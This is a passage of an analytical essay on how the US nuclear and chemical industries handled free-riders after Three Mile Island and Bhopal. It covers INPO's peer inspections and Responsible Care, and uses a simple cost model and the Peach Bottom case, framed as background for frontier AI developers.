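# How nuclear power and chemical companies dealt with free-riders after Three Mile Island and Bhopal, and what carries over to frontier AI

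## Three Mile Island, Bhopal and the two industry programs that followed

In industry self-regulation, the companies in an industry set rules for themselves and check one another's compliance. Two American industries that had frightened the public adopted it. Nuclear utilities, the companies that own and run reactors, founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Through INPO, they send engineers to inspect one another's plants. Chemical manufacturers adopted Responsible Care, a code of environmental, health and safety practice, in 1989, five years after a chemical release at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. The industry's main US trade association made the code a condition of membership.

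Both industries faced the same problem. Safety costs money, but some of the benefit goes to a company's competitors, because the public and regulators tend to judge the industry as a whole, which gives its companies a shared reputation. A free-rider is a company that benefits from other companies' safety efforts without making its own, such as a chemical maker that spends nothing on preventing leaks but gets better press because its larger rivals do.

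Scholars disagree about how far companies can solve the free-rider problem among themselves. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes a surprising success in the nuclear industry. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care and concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit penalties. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same problem, and how far they can solve it themselves depends a good deal on which of the two older industries they resemble.

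### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

An accident began in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, near Harrisburg, at four in the morning on March 28, 1979. Part of the reactor core melted, and small amounts of radioactive gas and iodine escaped, with no detectable effect on the health of workers or neighbors. The accident remains the worst in the history of US commercial nuclear power.

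President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, chaired by John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* called for strict federal standards but warned that a utility could meet every one of them and still be unsafe. It therefore recommended that the industry also "set and police its own standards of excellence". These would be written standards for management, quality assurance and operating procedures, and independent evaluators would judge whether plants met them. The report also called for a network to collect and analyze operating experience from every plant, so that each could learn from faults at the others. Within each company, it recommended a separate safety group that reported to senior management.

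In another recommendation, the commissioners asked the state agencies that set utilities' prices to consider safety explicitly when doing so. They worried that a utility would put off safety measures if its state agency was slow to let it recover the cost from customers.

The utilities had started before the commission gave this advice. The commissioners mentioned a "recently created" INPO as a possible home for the evaluation program. William Lee, a utility executive and INPO's first board chairman, dated the idea to April and May of 1979, within weeks of the accident. He was speaking at a public meeting on March 11, 1980, before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down (transcript in NRC, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). *Member Services*, an undated page of questions and answers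 about INPO, gives a different order of events, in which INPO was formally established in December 1979 in response to the commission's recommendations. Both accounts can be true if the formal step came last. The utilities acted while a presidential investigation was under way, so their move was probably not spontaneous.

Lee explained the motive by telling the commissioners that he and his colleagues had "equated safety with compliance with regulation" and had learned that this was wrong.

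Chauncey Starr, vice chairman of the utilities' joint research body, the Electric Power Research Institute, led the planning. The *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* sets out the plans of Starr and several utility committees for a staff of about 200, costing $55,000 each per year, and a budget of $11 million. By March 1980 INPO had that budget and 36 people, 11 of them on loan from utilities. Its president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus* and had helped set up the Navy's reactor inspection teams.

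Member utilities paid for all of it. Each owed about $39,000 per point, with one point for joining, one for each plant site and half a point for each reactor, so a company with a single two-reactor site paid about $117,000. Plant size did not affect the fee, except that very small plants received special treatment. A utility became eligible once it had begun building the safety-related parts of a plant. Of the 64 eligible utilities, 54 had already paid, and Lee told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that none had refused.

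INPO's members also govern it through an elected board of utility executives, and an advisory council of outsiders comments on its work. In 1980 that council included two former members of the Kemeny Commission. INPO then grew quickly. *INPO status and evaluation program*, a later report, lists a staff of 260 and a budget of $32 million. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) lists a budget of $81.6 million and 27 members. Although membership had fallen, every organization with legal responsibility for operating or building a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had belonged continuously since INPO began, according to the same report.

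Much about the new body was still unsettled in March 1980. Wilkinson told the NRC commissioners that he expected inspection results to become part of the public record, but later in the meeting Lee said that each utility would decide for itself whether to publish. (By 2007 the members and INPO had agreed to keep the reports confidential.) Two commissioners had also understood that a plant's inspection results would decide whether its owner could buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a new insurer the utilities were setting up for themselves. The INPO delegation replied that lawyers had advised against requiring INPO membership to join NEIL because of antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors. NEIL had agreed in principle to link its insurance to INPO at some later date. Lee thought utilities would follow INPO's recommendations anyway, since the NRC's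 reaction to a utility that did not would affect that utility's ability to raise money.

This reliance on the regulator's reaction matters because INPO could not compel utilities itself. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, notes that INPO had no legal authority over utilities and that the industry had not set INPO up to replace the NRC.

### Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care

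In 1984 a large release of toxic chemicals from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, calls the disaster a defining event for the American chemical industry's image problem, but the problem was older. Congress had passed the major environmental laws in the 1970s, and by 1980 many chemical managers felt that government officials were running their industry as well as regulating it.

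Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favorable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%, while the unfavorable share rose from 40% to 58%, according to the industry trade association's polls, as reported by King and Lenox. Unfavorable views already outnumbered favorable ones in 1980, four years before Bhopal, and figures for only two years cannot separate the disaster's effect from that of everything else that happened in the decade. The industry also decided to adopt its program before the 1990 poll, so the executives who made that decision had seen public opinion worsen but had not seen the 1990 figures.

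Another finding probably mattered more to them. Except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a company could do little for its reputation by advertising a clean record.

Nash's explanation is that most chemical companies sell to other manufacturers, not consumers, so people hear about the risks but don't notice the benefits. Drug companies make chemicals too, and she cites a 1998 study that put US deaths from the side effects of medicines above 100,000 a year. But patients feel better after taking a medicine, and the drug industry had no plans for its own code.

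The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), which later renamed itself the American Chemistry Council (ACC), took up the problem. A handful of sulfuric acid producers had founded it in 1872 to protect members from harmful government regulation. It was an unlikely body to police them, because a trade association depends on its members' dues, and a company that dislikes its rules can resign and still benefit from its lobbying. Nash counts only about seven national trade associations in the United States, out of thousands, that had written environmental codes.

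On her account and on King and Lenox's, the chemical industry was different because it had a few very large companies. A firm the size of DuPont carries so much of the industry's reputation that it may gain enough from a better public image to cover the cost of a program, even when smaller firms contribute nothing. The economist Mancur Olson had made the general argument in 1965 that small groups, or groups with one or two dominant members, can provide a common good that a large group of equals would not.

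Responsible Care began in Canada. In the United States, the CMA's board voted in 1989 to make adoption a condition of membership, and King and Lenox date the program to October of that year. The association's stated aims were to improve its members' environmental and safety performance and, by doing so, the public's opinion of them. Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes of management practice, which let each company set its own targets and at first had no deadline. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash, only a consultant the association had hired to add up the totals could see how an individual company was doing.

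In its first years, Responsible Care met only half of the definition of self-regulation given at the start of this section. The companies had set rules for themselves but did not check whether the others followed them.

### Laggards, adverse selection and moral hazard

A laggard is a company, inside a program or outside it, whose safety performance is well below its peers', such as a utility whose reactors have emergency shutdowns several times as often as everyone else's. A laggard is not necessarily a free-rider, since a utility can spend heavily on safety and still run its plants badly. Wilkinson seems to have had this kind of member in mind when he told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that some plants were behind in investment, training or staff, and that INPO would offer them help as well as evaluation.

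The other two terms come from the economics of insurance and describe ways a program can fail. Adverse selection occurs when the worst performers join because membership hides their weakness. A chemical company with a long record of toxic releases, for example, has more to gain from the Responsible Care name than one that its neighbors already trust. Moral hazard occurs when members relax their efforts because membership or insurance protects them. For example, a utility might cut operator training because NEIL would pay for replacement electricity after an accident.

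King and Lenox attribute both dangers to a "smoke screen". When every member displays the same code, outsiders can no longer see the small differences in behavior that helped them pick out the bad companies. A member that has an accident can also point to the code as proof that it followed accepted practice. This works only while outsiders have no good way to measure what members do, so the dangers shrink if someone competent inspects the members or publishes their results.

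Adverse selection also requires that companies be able to stay out. If every nuclear operator in the country belongs to INPO, membership cannot disproportionately attract the bad ones, and the remaining worries are moral hazard and laggards. Chemical companies could choose whether to join Responsible Care, so that program was vulnerable to all three problems.

Some scholars think this is too gloomy and argue that a code can change behavior without formal penalties, because executives dislike embarrassment in front of their peers, new norms take hold inside companies, and members learn useful techniques from one another. The CMA's leaders relied on this view. They held thousands of meetings a year, where well-run companies could find slower ones and press them to improve, and one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had a policy of revoking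 the membership of companies that persistently ignored the code, but when King and Lenox wrote, about a decade after the program began, it had never done so.

INPO had not expelled anyone either. Its procedure for members that refuse to cooperate ends in suspension, and in 2007 INPO reported that it had never needed to use it. So the lack of expulsions cannot explain any difference in results between the two programs. The table lists the other differences between them when they began. The figure of about 180 chemical companies is King and Lenox's count from the late 1990s, and the number in 1989 may have been somewhat different.

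| | INPO, March 1980 | Responsible Care, from October 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 64 eligible utilities, of which 54 had paid their dues | About 180 members of the CMA |
| Share of the industry | Every utility operating or building a nuclear plant, once the last dues arrived | A majority of US chemical output by volume |
| Who checks compliance | INPO's own teams, with engineers on loan from other utilities | Each company checks itself, and its chief executive signs the result |
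| Penalty | None yet beyond pressure from INPO and other utilities; a link to insurance planned | Loss of membership on paper; pressure from other members in practice |
| Government body behind the program | The NRC, which can shut a reactor down | None with a role in the code; officials enforce pollution law separately |

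## Why one company's accident costs all the others

After Three Mile Island, William Lee, INPO's first chairman, said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." A licensee is a company with an NRC license to run a reactor. Lee meant that an event at any American plant would affect all the others, however well their owners ran them. Rees, who took his book's title from the remark and drew on well over a hundred interviews, argues that this dependence explains why the utilities were willing to inspect and pressure one another.

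Much of the cost reached other utilities through their regulator. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) notes that by 1983 utilities had cancelled several proposed plants, safety rules had become tighter, and the NRC had delayed certifying newly completed plants. These delays cost utilities money because of an accident at another company's reactor.

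King, Lenox and Barnett described a similar dependence in 2002 and called it a "reputation commons". A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody owns, such as an ocean fishery. Its users tend to ruin it, because each gets the full benefit of his own use but bears only a fraction of the damage. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King argue that an industry's shared reputation works the same way. To explain why companies share a reputation, they draw on the economist Jean Tirole, who argued that people see individual behavior imperfectly and so rely on what they know about the group.

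A rival's conduct can also hurt a company without damaging the company's reputation. The US government could not work out which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the cleanup. After Bhopal, according to one insurance broker, underwriters were ready to refuse to insure anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no hazard to the public.

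Chemical executives made much the same point as Lee. Dave Buzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, said Dow could have the best record in the world and still suffer from another company's accident. Warren Anderson, the chairman of Union Carbide, said Bhopal was an issue for the industry and not for his company, but he had an obvious interest in spreading the blame.

### What a precaution is worth, and to whom

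A small model makes the incentive precise. An industry has N companies. One of them can buy a precaution that costs c and lowers its chance of an accident by p. An accident costs the company that has it L, in repairs, lawsuits and lost production. It also costs every company in the industry, including that one, S in lost reputation. A company that considers only its own money buys the precaution if

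p(L + S) ≥ c

The industry as a whole counts the loss of reputation N times, so it wants the company to buy the precaution if

p(L + NS) ≥ c

In an example with invented numbers, one of an industry's 50 companies can spend $30 million on a precaution that lowers its chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost that company $1 billion, and would also cost each of the 50 companies $200 million in damage to its reputation. The company's own expected gain from the precaution is 1% of $1.2 billion, or $12 million, so it does not spend the $30 million. The expected gain to all 50 companies is 1% of $11 billion, or $110 million, so the industry as a whole would be better off if it did. The other $98 million goes to the 49 rivals, at $2 million each.

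Every company faces the same choice, and the table gives the expected result for any one of them.

| | The other 49 buy the precaution | None of the other 49 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| This company buys it | gains $80 million | loses $18 million |
| This company does not | gains $98 million | gains nothing |

Whatever the others do, the company is $18 million better off without the precaution. If all 50 companies reason this way, nobody buys it, and each gives up the $80 million it would have gained if they had all bought it.

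A penalty can persuade a company to take the precaution. The company complies when the fine for skipping it, multiplied by the probability of being caught, is at least $18 million. If inspectors catch nine offenders in ten, a fine of $20 million is enough, but if they catch only one in ten, the fine must be $180 million. A trade association will struggle to impose a fine near that size, because antitrust law restricts its penalties and a member can resign instead of paying. When companies grade themselves, as they did in the early years of Responsible Care, the probability of being caught is close to zero and hardly any fine is large enough.

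The free-rider problem also depends on the size of S. With the other numbers unchanged, the precaution is worthwhile for the industry as a whole once S reaches $40 million, but a company acting alone does not buy it until S reaches $2 billion. Between those figures, there is a free-rider problem. Suppose a disaster makes the public more nervous and S rises from $20 million to $200 million. The precaution is now worthwhile for the industry, but each company's own gain from it has risen only from $10.2 million to $12 million. That may be why industries tend to organize after a disaster and why their members still need watching.

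So being hostage to one another's accidents gives companies a reason to police each other, but very little extra reason to behave well themselves. In the example, a company should welcome inspections and fines that bind everyone, itself included, as long as its share of the cost is below $80 million. INPO's first dues were tiny compared with stakes of this kind. But policing has its own free-rider problem. A company that confronts a laggard alone bears the whole cost of the dispute and gets $2 million of the benefit, so it would rather a rival did it. Compulsory dues and permanent inspectors avoid this problem because no company has to volunteer.

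### Small groups and very large companies

King and Lenox used Olson's argument to explain why DuPont would support Responsible Care, and it fits the same model. Suppose an accident always costs the industry $10 billion in reputation, and that loss is divided among fewer and fewer companies of equal size. The numbers are again invented.

| Number of companies | Reputation loss to each | Own gain from the precaution | Shortfall against the $30 million cost |
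|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $200 million | $12 million | $18 million |
| 20 | $500 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| 10 | $1 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| 5 | $2 billion | $30 million | none |

In a group of five, each company bears enough of the shared loss to buy the precaution without the threat of a penalty. Larger groups fall further short on precautions, and Olson concluded that they need sanctions.

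One very large member can have a similar effect. If one of 50 companies carries a fifth of the industry's reputation, or $2 billion, the other 49 split the remaining $8 billion at about $163 million each. The large company buys the precaution for its own plants. An accident at any small company would also cost the large one $2 billion, so a precaution there is worth $20 million to it. The precaution costs a small company about $18.4 million more than it is worth to that company, so the large company gains by paying the difference, even though the small one is still free-riding. Trade journalists did report that large chemical companies helped small ones under Responsible Care, and King and Lenox suggest that the largest may have hoped to spread their own technology through the program.

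King and Lenox note that researchers have tested Olson's theory many times with conflicting results. Both industries had more than 50 companies, the group size in the top row of the table, where the model predicts that most members will not act without a penalty.

The model also assumes that each company's precautions are worth the same whatever the others do. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, treats an industry's reputation as a "weak link" good, where the worst performer sets the level for everyone. If that is right, a well-run company gains little by improving its own plants further and a good deal by helping the worst company improve, so laggards matter more than they do in the model.

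### What other utilities lost after Three Mile Island

Share prices give a rough measure of S. Researchers work out how a company's shares usually move with the stock market, predict how they would have moved without the accident, and count any difference as the accident's effect. The result is a net figure, because rivals can also gain when customers switch to them. The effect has sometimes been large in other industries. Barnett and King cite a finding that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

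Bowen, Castanias and Daley applied the method to 83 electric utilities, and Aktar (2005) reviews their results in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents*. Five weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the average utility had lost 4% of its value. The loss was 6.6% for utilities with at least 20% of their capacity in nuclear plants, and 6.9% for those with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built Three Mile Island's reactors.

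The last two figures are close together. If investors had mainly feared a defect in one make of reactor, they should have marked down the Babcock & Wilcox utilities much more than other nuclear utilities. They seem to have marked down nuclear power in general, though the two groups probably overlap. Bond investors reacted similarly. By Aktar's account, *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) found that the extra interest lenders demand for risk rose for all electric utilities, and rose much more for those with nuclear plants.

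Investors did distinguish somewhat among utilities. Aktar studied share prices after Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and found larger losses at utilities already in trouble with the NRC and at those with reactors near cities. The finding about cities is approximate because his population figures date from after 1990. American utilities lost value after Chernobyl even though nearly all their reactors had a different basic design from the Soviet one.

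Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, came to a different conclusion. They compared 17 utilities that ran nuclear plants with 28 that had no nuclear investment, using weekly returns for 60 weeks before and after the accident. Shares in General Public Utilities, which owned the plant, fell steeply, while the other utilities' cumulative unexpected returns fluctuated around zero. After adjusting for changes in how risky the shares were and for patterns that carried over from one week to the next, they found no significant loss for any group. They repeated the result in *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (1986) and noted that it conflicted with the findings of Bowen, Castanias and Daley.

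I would not put much weight on the adjusted result, because it also shows no significant loss for General Public Utilities, which had cut its dividend and warned its stockholders of bankruptcy.

The adjusted test checks for an average weekly loss over the whole 60 weeks. A fall of 6.6% over that period is about 0.1% a week, which would be too small to detect because the nuclear group's returns typically varied by about 2% from week to week. The unadjusted figures are stronger evidence against a lasting loss. Most likely, other utilities lost a few percent in the first weeks and later recovered at least some of it.

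### Chemical accidents before and after Responsible Care

Barnett and King asked whether losses of this kind shrank once the chemical industry had its program. They searched newspapers and news wires for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and found 359 candidates, but could establish the basic facts for only 123. They dropped 15 accidents that injured nobody, 15 that coincided with other company news, and Bhopal itself, because it was so extreme. For each of the remaining 92, they measured the unexpected change over five days in the share prices of other companies with chemical operations, from a sample of 735 companies.

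The companies that had the accidents lost about 1% on average. The table gives the estimated loss for other companies with plants in the same branch of the industry, after an accident of average severity.

| Period | Loss to other companies in the same branch |
|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal (December 1984) | about 0.3% |
| 1985 to 1989 | about 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000, with Responsible Care in place | negligible |

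Between Bhopal and Responsible Care, an accident seems to have cost a rival about the same share of its value as it cost the company responsible, although the 1% figure for the responsible companies covers all 21 years.

The first row is the weakest because only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal, which probably means a handful of accidents. The full data set's 30,751 observations come from just 92 accidents, and shares in one industry tend to move together in any given week, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. The fall after 1989 is based on more data.

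Barnett and King also tested other possible causes of a fall after 1989. The public might have forgotten Bhopal, for example, so they added a measure of the time since the accident to their model, but it had no significant effect. The main pattern held after they allowed for differences between years and for the kinds of company that choose to join.

Barnett and King found that before the Responsible Care program, an accident at a member of the trade association hurt other companies more than an accident at a non-member did. That extra harm disappeared under the program. But members were no better protected than non-members from accidents at other companies.

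This made free-riding by staying out more attractive, because a company outside the program got the same protection as one inside it. Yet companies kept joining. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, followed chemical companies over ten years and found evidence that they took part to keep a generally useful program alive, not to win benefits reserved for members. Barnett and King mention that large chemical companies may instead have used their buying power to make suppliers join, but they knew of only a few anecdotes. Both explanations account for membership better than for compliance, because paying dues and signing a code costs little, and a company can do both without buying the $30 million precaution.

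### Smaller losses without safer plants

Barnett and King knew of several studies, including King's own, in which members of such programs had not improved faster than non-members. They concluded that scholars had misunderstood what the programs were for. Responsible Care may have reduced the losses by communicating with the public. Its first code required companies to tell their neighbors about risks, and members gave thousands of plant tours while the association spent millions on advertising. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his old fears. Barnett and King did not measure how much any company communicated, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

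If the guess is right, it matters whether the reassurance was accurate. A Monsanto executive complained after Bhopal that minor spills had become front-page news. If he was right and investors were overreacting, the plant tours corrected a mistake and did no harm. But if each accident was a fair sign of poor safety elsewhere in the industry, the program removed a warning. Share prices cannot show which is true, because they reflect what investors expect accidents to cost companies, and much of the danger falls on people who live nearby.

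In the model, reassurance lowers S but does not change p or L. Suppose S falls from $200 million back to $20 million. The precaution is then worth $20 million to the whole industry, less than the $30 million it costs, so the companies no longer have a collective reason to insist on it. Each company's own gain falls from $12 million to $10.2 million, which raises the expected penalty needed for compliance from $18 million to $19.8 million. Suppose an accident also does $5 billion of harm to neighbors who are never compensated. The precaution is still worth $50 million to them, as it was before the advertising. A program can therefore succeed for its members while leaving the public no safer and the industry under less pressure than before.

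S can also shrink because outsiders learn to tell companies apart, which has better consequences because the loss then falls on the company that had the accident. If an accident cost its owner $3 billion and cost rivals nothing, every company in the example would buy the precaution without any penalty. Barnett and King tested one version of this. If investors had treated membership in Responsible Care as a mark of quality, members should have had extra protection, but Barnett and King did not find it. They argue that membership can work as such a mark only if the program can keep poor performers out and credibly check compliance, usually through an outside auditor. Responsible Care could do neither in the years they studied.

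## How the nuclear industry inspects plants and presses the weak ones

INPO sends teams to inspect every member's plants, whereas chemical companies graded themselves in the early years of Responsible Care. Over the years, INPO has found several ways to press the owners of plants that do badly.

### An evaluation from start to finish

By 2007 INPO evaluated each American plant about every two years, and it said the usual team had 15 to 20 people. Teams included INPO staff, senior reactor operators and specialists on loan from other utilities, and an industry executive as an adviser. The utility under inspection also supplied people. In 2006 utilities lent INPO more than 600 employees for such short assignments.

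The loans keep INPO's permanent staff down to about 300. They probably also make criticism harder to dismiss, because some of it comes from people who run reactors. Those people also take ideas home to their own plants. About every six years, a review by the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body with similar methods, replaces INPO's. Its team includes foreign engineers.

The team judges a plant against written performance objectives, which INPO and the utilities draw up together and which often go beyond the NRC's rules. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, compared them to an open-book quiz in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), presumably because every plant knows the questions beforehand. The objectives cover operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, and matters that cut across departments,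 such as safety culture.

Much of the team's work is watching crews as they respond to simulated emergencies and, when the timing allows, refuel and start up reactors. INPO keeps its notes private, but many of its papers on Peach Bottom, a pair of reactors in Pennsylvania that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran, reached the NRC's public files. They came with Austin (1988), a letter to the NRC from John Austin, the company's president.

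An INPO team spent two weeks at Peach Bottom in December 1985. Its observers saw control room supervisors take over a shift without inspecting the control panels or reading the log books. One supervisor thought a pump was out of service when it was running. One operator telephoned his relief and told him to come up for the handover because INPO was there. The operator told the observer that handovers normally happened in the locker room and that supervisors knew.

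INPO began grading plants in 1983, when it gave the chief executives at their annual workshop a set of indicators for each plant, including an overall assessment. Its board then decided that INPO should make an overall assessment after every evaluation and give it privately to the chief executive. The grade sheet INPO gave Philadelphia Electric in October 1987 defines five grades, roughly as follows.

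| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent; sets or meets the industry's best standards in most areas, with no significant weaknesses |
| 2 | Exemplary; meets the best standards in many areas, with no significant weaknesses |
| 3 | In keeping with the high standards nuclear power requires, but needs improvement in a number of areas |
| 4 | Generally in keeping with those standards, but with significant weaknesses in several areas |
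| 5 | Below the industry's acceptable standard; the margin of safety is measurably smaller and managers must act at once |

The grade depends on the judgment of INPO's team managers and senior staff, not on a formula. In 2007 INPO reported that it had not given a 5 for more than a decade. The number of plants with a 1 or a 2 had stayed about the same while the standards rose.

An evaluation ends with an exit meeting, which the utility's chief executive attends. The team presents its findings and hands over a detailed package. INPO's representatives tell the chief executive the grade and may add opinions, often about managers, that they leave out of the written report. The utility then replies in writing with the corrections it plans, and INPO includes the replies in the final report. The next evaluation team checks whether the utility made those corrections.

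A poor grade brings INPO back sooner. After Peach Bottom got a 5 in January 1986, a small team returned in April to check progress, and INPO planned the next full evaluation within nine months. By 2007 INPO had also added a special oversight board for plants that stay weak or decline sharply. The board, made up of INPO and utility executives, reviews the recovery at regular intervals. INPO also evaluates the headquarters of companies with several plants every four to six years, because a plant's problems may start there.

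### Training programs and reports of operating events

INPO's work on training is closer to university accreditation. The utilities set up the National Academy for Nuclear Training in 1985 and put INPO in charge. Each plant needs accredited training programs for a dozen kinds of job, from shift manager to chemistry technician. The plant assesses its own programs, a team from INPO and the industry visits, and the National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them. Five people sit on the board at a time, and no more than two may come from utilities. The NRC nominates some of the candidates.

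Accreditation lasts four years. In 2006 the board renewed 148 of the 160 programs it reviewed and put the other 12, at two plants, on probation for six months. Both plants spent money on improvements and had their accreditation renewed. The NRC accepts accreditation as a way to meet its training rules, so a plant that lost it would be in trouble with its regulator as well as its peers.

Accreditation is weaker evidence of what a plant does day to day. In October 1987 INPO found that Peach Bottom had failed to carry out or maintain key parts of its accredited programs.

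Utilities also tell one another about mishaps through INPO. They send it more than 2,000 reports a year, or 30 to 40 from each plant, typically within 50 days of the event. INPO's staff look for events that could be warning signs of something worse and send out notices at three levels of importance. Members must act on the recommendations in the most important notices, called Significant Operating Experience Reports, and evaluation teams check that they have. When one plant found scoring in a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, which supplies electricity if the grid fails, others could inspect their own generators before they broke down.

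Ellis says such sharing is easier in the nuclear industry than elsewhere because plants use nearly identical technology, so one plant's fault is likely to be relevant to another, and because the companies have no trade secrets to protect. A company that reports a mishap mainly risks embarrassment, and it reports only to other members and participants in INPO's network.

A plant that receives a warning still has to act on it. In December 1983 INPO wrote to utilities about a series of mistakes with control rods, which operators insert into a reactor to slow the reaction, and then issued a formal report. Peach Bottom's training coordinator put the report on the monthly required reading for licensed operators, but the operations engineer removed it. In March 1986 operators there mishandled control rods.

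An INPO employee who visited a week later thought poor training was probably not a major cause, since the plant's lessons covered the subject. But none of the four operators involved had graduated from the accredited initial program. INPO's president, Zack Pate, was more critical and complained to the company's executives that they had not taught their operators about the earlier mistakes at other plants.

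### Why the reports are confidential

INPO's confidential evaluation reports go to the utility, to INPO's board and, with the utility's permission, to NEIL. At the end of its 1987 evaluation of Peach Bottom, INPO gave the utility a limited set of numbered copies of its detailed findings. It asked the utility to return or destroy them within 30 days of the final report and planned to destroy its own notes in the same period.

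INPO's representative said at the time that people unfamiliar with the process could misinterpret the details. Members also try to keep INPO documents out of lawsuits. Candor is probably also a large part of the reason. An engineer who expects his admissions to appear in a newspaper or in court will tell inspectors less, and INPO's staff may soften what they write if the public will read it. Ellis lists confidentiality, along with tough language and numerical grades, among the things that make members accountable.

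Keeping the grades secret disadvantages the public. People who live near a plant cannot learn its grade, and outsiders cannot check whether INPO grades fairly or has become lenient with its members. Secrecy also keeps the industry's reputation shared, since investors and neighbors cannot use the grades to tell good operators from bad ones.

The NRC is better informed than the public. INPO encourages each plant to let NRC staff read its INPO results on site. If INPO learns of a defect that federal rules require someone to report, it must make sure the report reaches the NRC.

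State governments have no such arrangement. According to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, an activist group, Pennsylvania's environmental department ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO in September 1988 to release files on their investigations of Peach Bottom, after failing for months to persuade them. The plant had been shut for a year and a half by then. The company appealed, and the state got access to confidential material under an agreement the following February.

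### How the pressure rises

Ellis attributes the industry's early unity to one strong leader, William Lee, and to an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. But Mike Wallace, a former utility executive, recalled in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011) that some members challenged INPO during its first five years. He said that senior executives responded with a review that gave INPO more authority, and that INPO demanded more accountability from its members.

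Wallace does not name the rebels or list the new powers. The grades and the training academy date from about the same years, so they may have been part of the response. By October 1987 INPO was also urging every chief executive to show his grade to his board of directors, which would make it hard for directors to claim later that they hadn't known about a 5. According to INPO's grade sheet, it did this because of a commitment it had made after an industry report on leadership.

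The mildest form of pressure is showing chief executives how their plants compare. They meet once a year at INPO's conference, and Wallace puts attendance at 100%. Rees describes a closed session in which INPO's president shows them one another's latest grades, by name. An executive whose plant has a 5 sits among people who know that an accident there would cost them money. INPO also gives each chief executive a bar chart of all plants' grades, with their own plant marked.

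If that fails, INPO's president writes to the chief executive or visits him. Under a procedure that INPO's board approved, he can then go to the company's directors. Wallace lists a change of executives as one possible result. INPO can also ask a utility to close a plant or keep it closed, which the 1987 grade sheet reserves for plants without an adequate margin of safety. The last step is suspension from membership, which would make insurance hard to get. According to Ellis, the utility executives on INPO's board add to the pressure by criticizing their peers and helping to deliver the message.

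In 2007, INPO's list of these steps did not include telling the NRC what it had found, though INPO did ask for that at Peach Bottom.

### Two years of warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO's fourth evaluation of Peach Bottom, in December 1984, found that performance was declining. At the exit meeting in January 1985, INPO added opinions that described managers and supervisors who would not confront or correct poor work. Plant managers thought headquarters might overrule them if they enforced higher standards. James Lee Everett, Philadelphia Electric's chairman and chief executive, got a copy. That June, an NRC inspector saw a reactor operator who appeared to be asleep on duty.

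INPO held its next evaluation early, in December 1985. Before the exit meeting, Pate wrote to Everett that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". The observers had listed 431 deficiencies, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. Some operators had been reading unauthorized material on duty. INPO gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. It had evaluated 44 plants since its previous visit, and only three others had received a 5.

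The company's managers came to the exit meeting ready to dispute the findings. They won the argument on four or five of them, and the discussion got stuck there. Pate followed up with a special letter, pointing out that even if INPO threw out a fifth of the 431 items, Peach Bottom would still have many more than most plants. He told Everett that performance would not improve until Everett personally acknowledged the need for real change and told his staff so.

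Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting, and that his own managers had challenged the findings to help INPO improve its inspections. But he accepted that the plant's management needed significant improvement, and he promised to keep working until INPO rated Peach Bottom among the best.

The team that came back in April 1986 saw improvement in several areas. It also recorded that a shift technical adviser, who gives the crew engineering advice, had crept up behind the operator at the controls of a running reactor and kicked him behind the knee, buckling his legs. On another occasion the adviser threw a pad of paper at an operator. The supervisors who saw it did not correct him. Pate sent Everett these notes in May.

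The NRC was pressing the company over the same problems, with no more success. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors and described the operators as generally complacent. The NRC's senior staff official wrote to Everett and then met the company's managers in August. In November the NRC's chairman met Everett privately in Atlanta.

INPO evaluated the plant again in October 1986 and improved its grade from 5 to 4. The evaluation had 23 findings that repeated or carried over old problems, compared with 25 the year before and 26 the year before that. INPO also counted 20 events in 22 months that it attributed to inadequate guidance and supervision of operators. By these figures, the plant had hardly changed. The NRC closed it less than five months later.

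### The shutdown and Pate's letter

Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers in late 1986 and assigned them to the operating shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's management what they saw, and when nothing improved, they went to the NRC.

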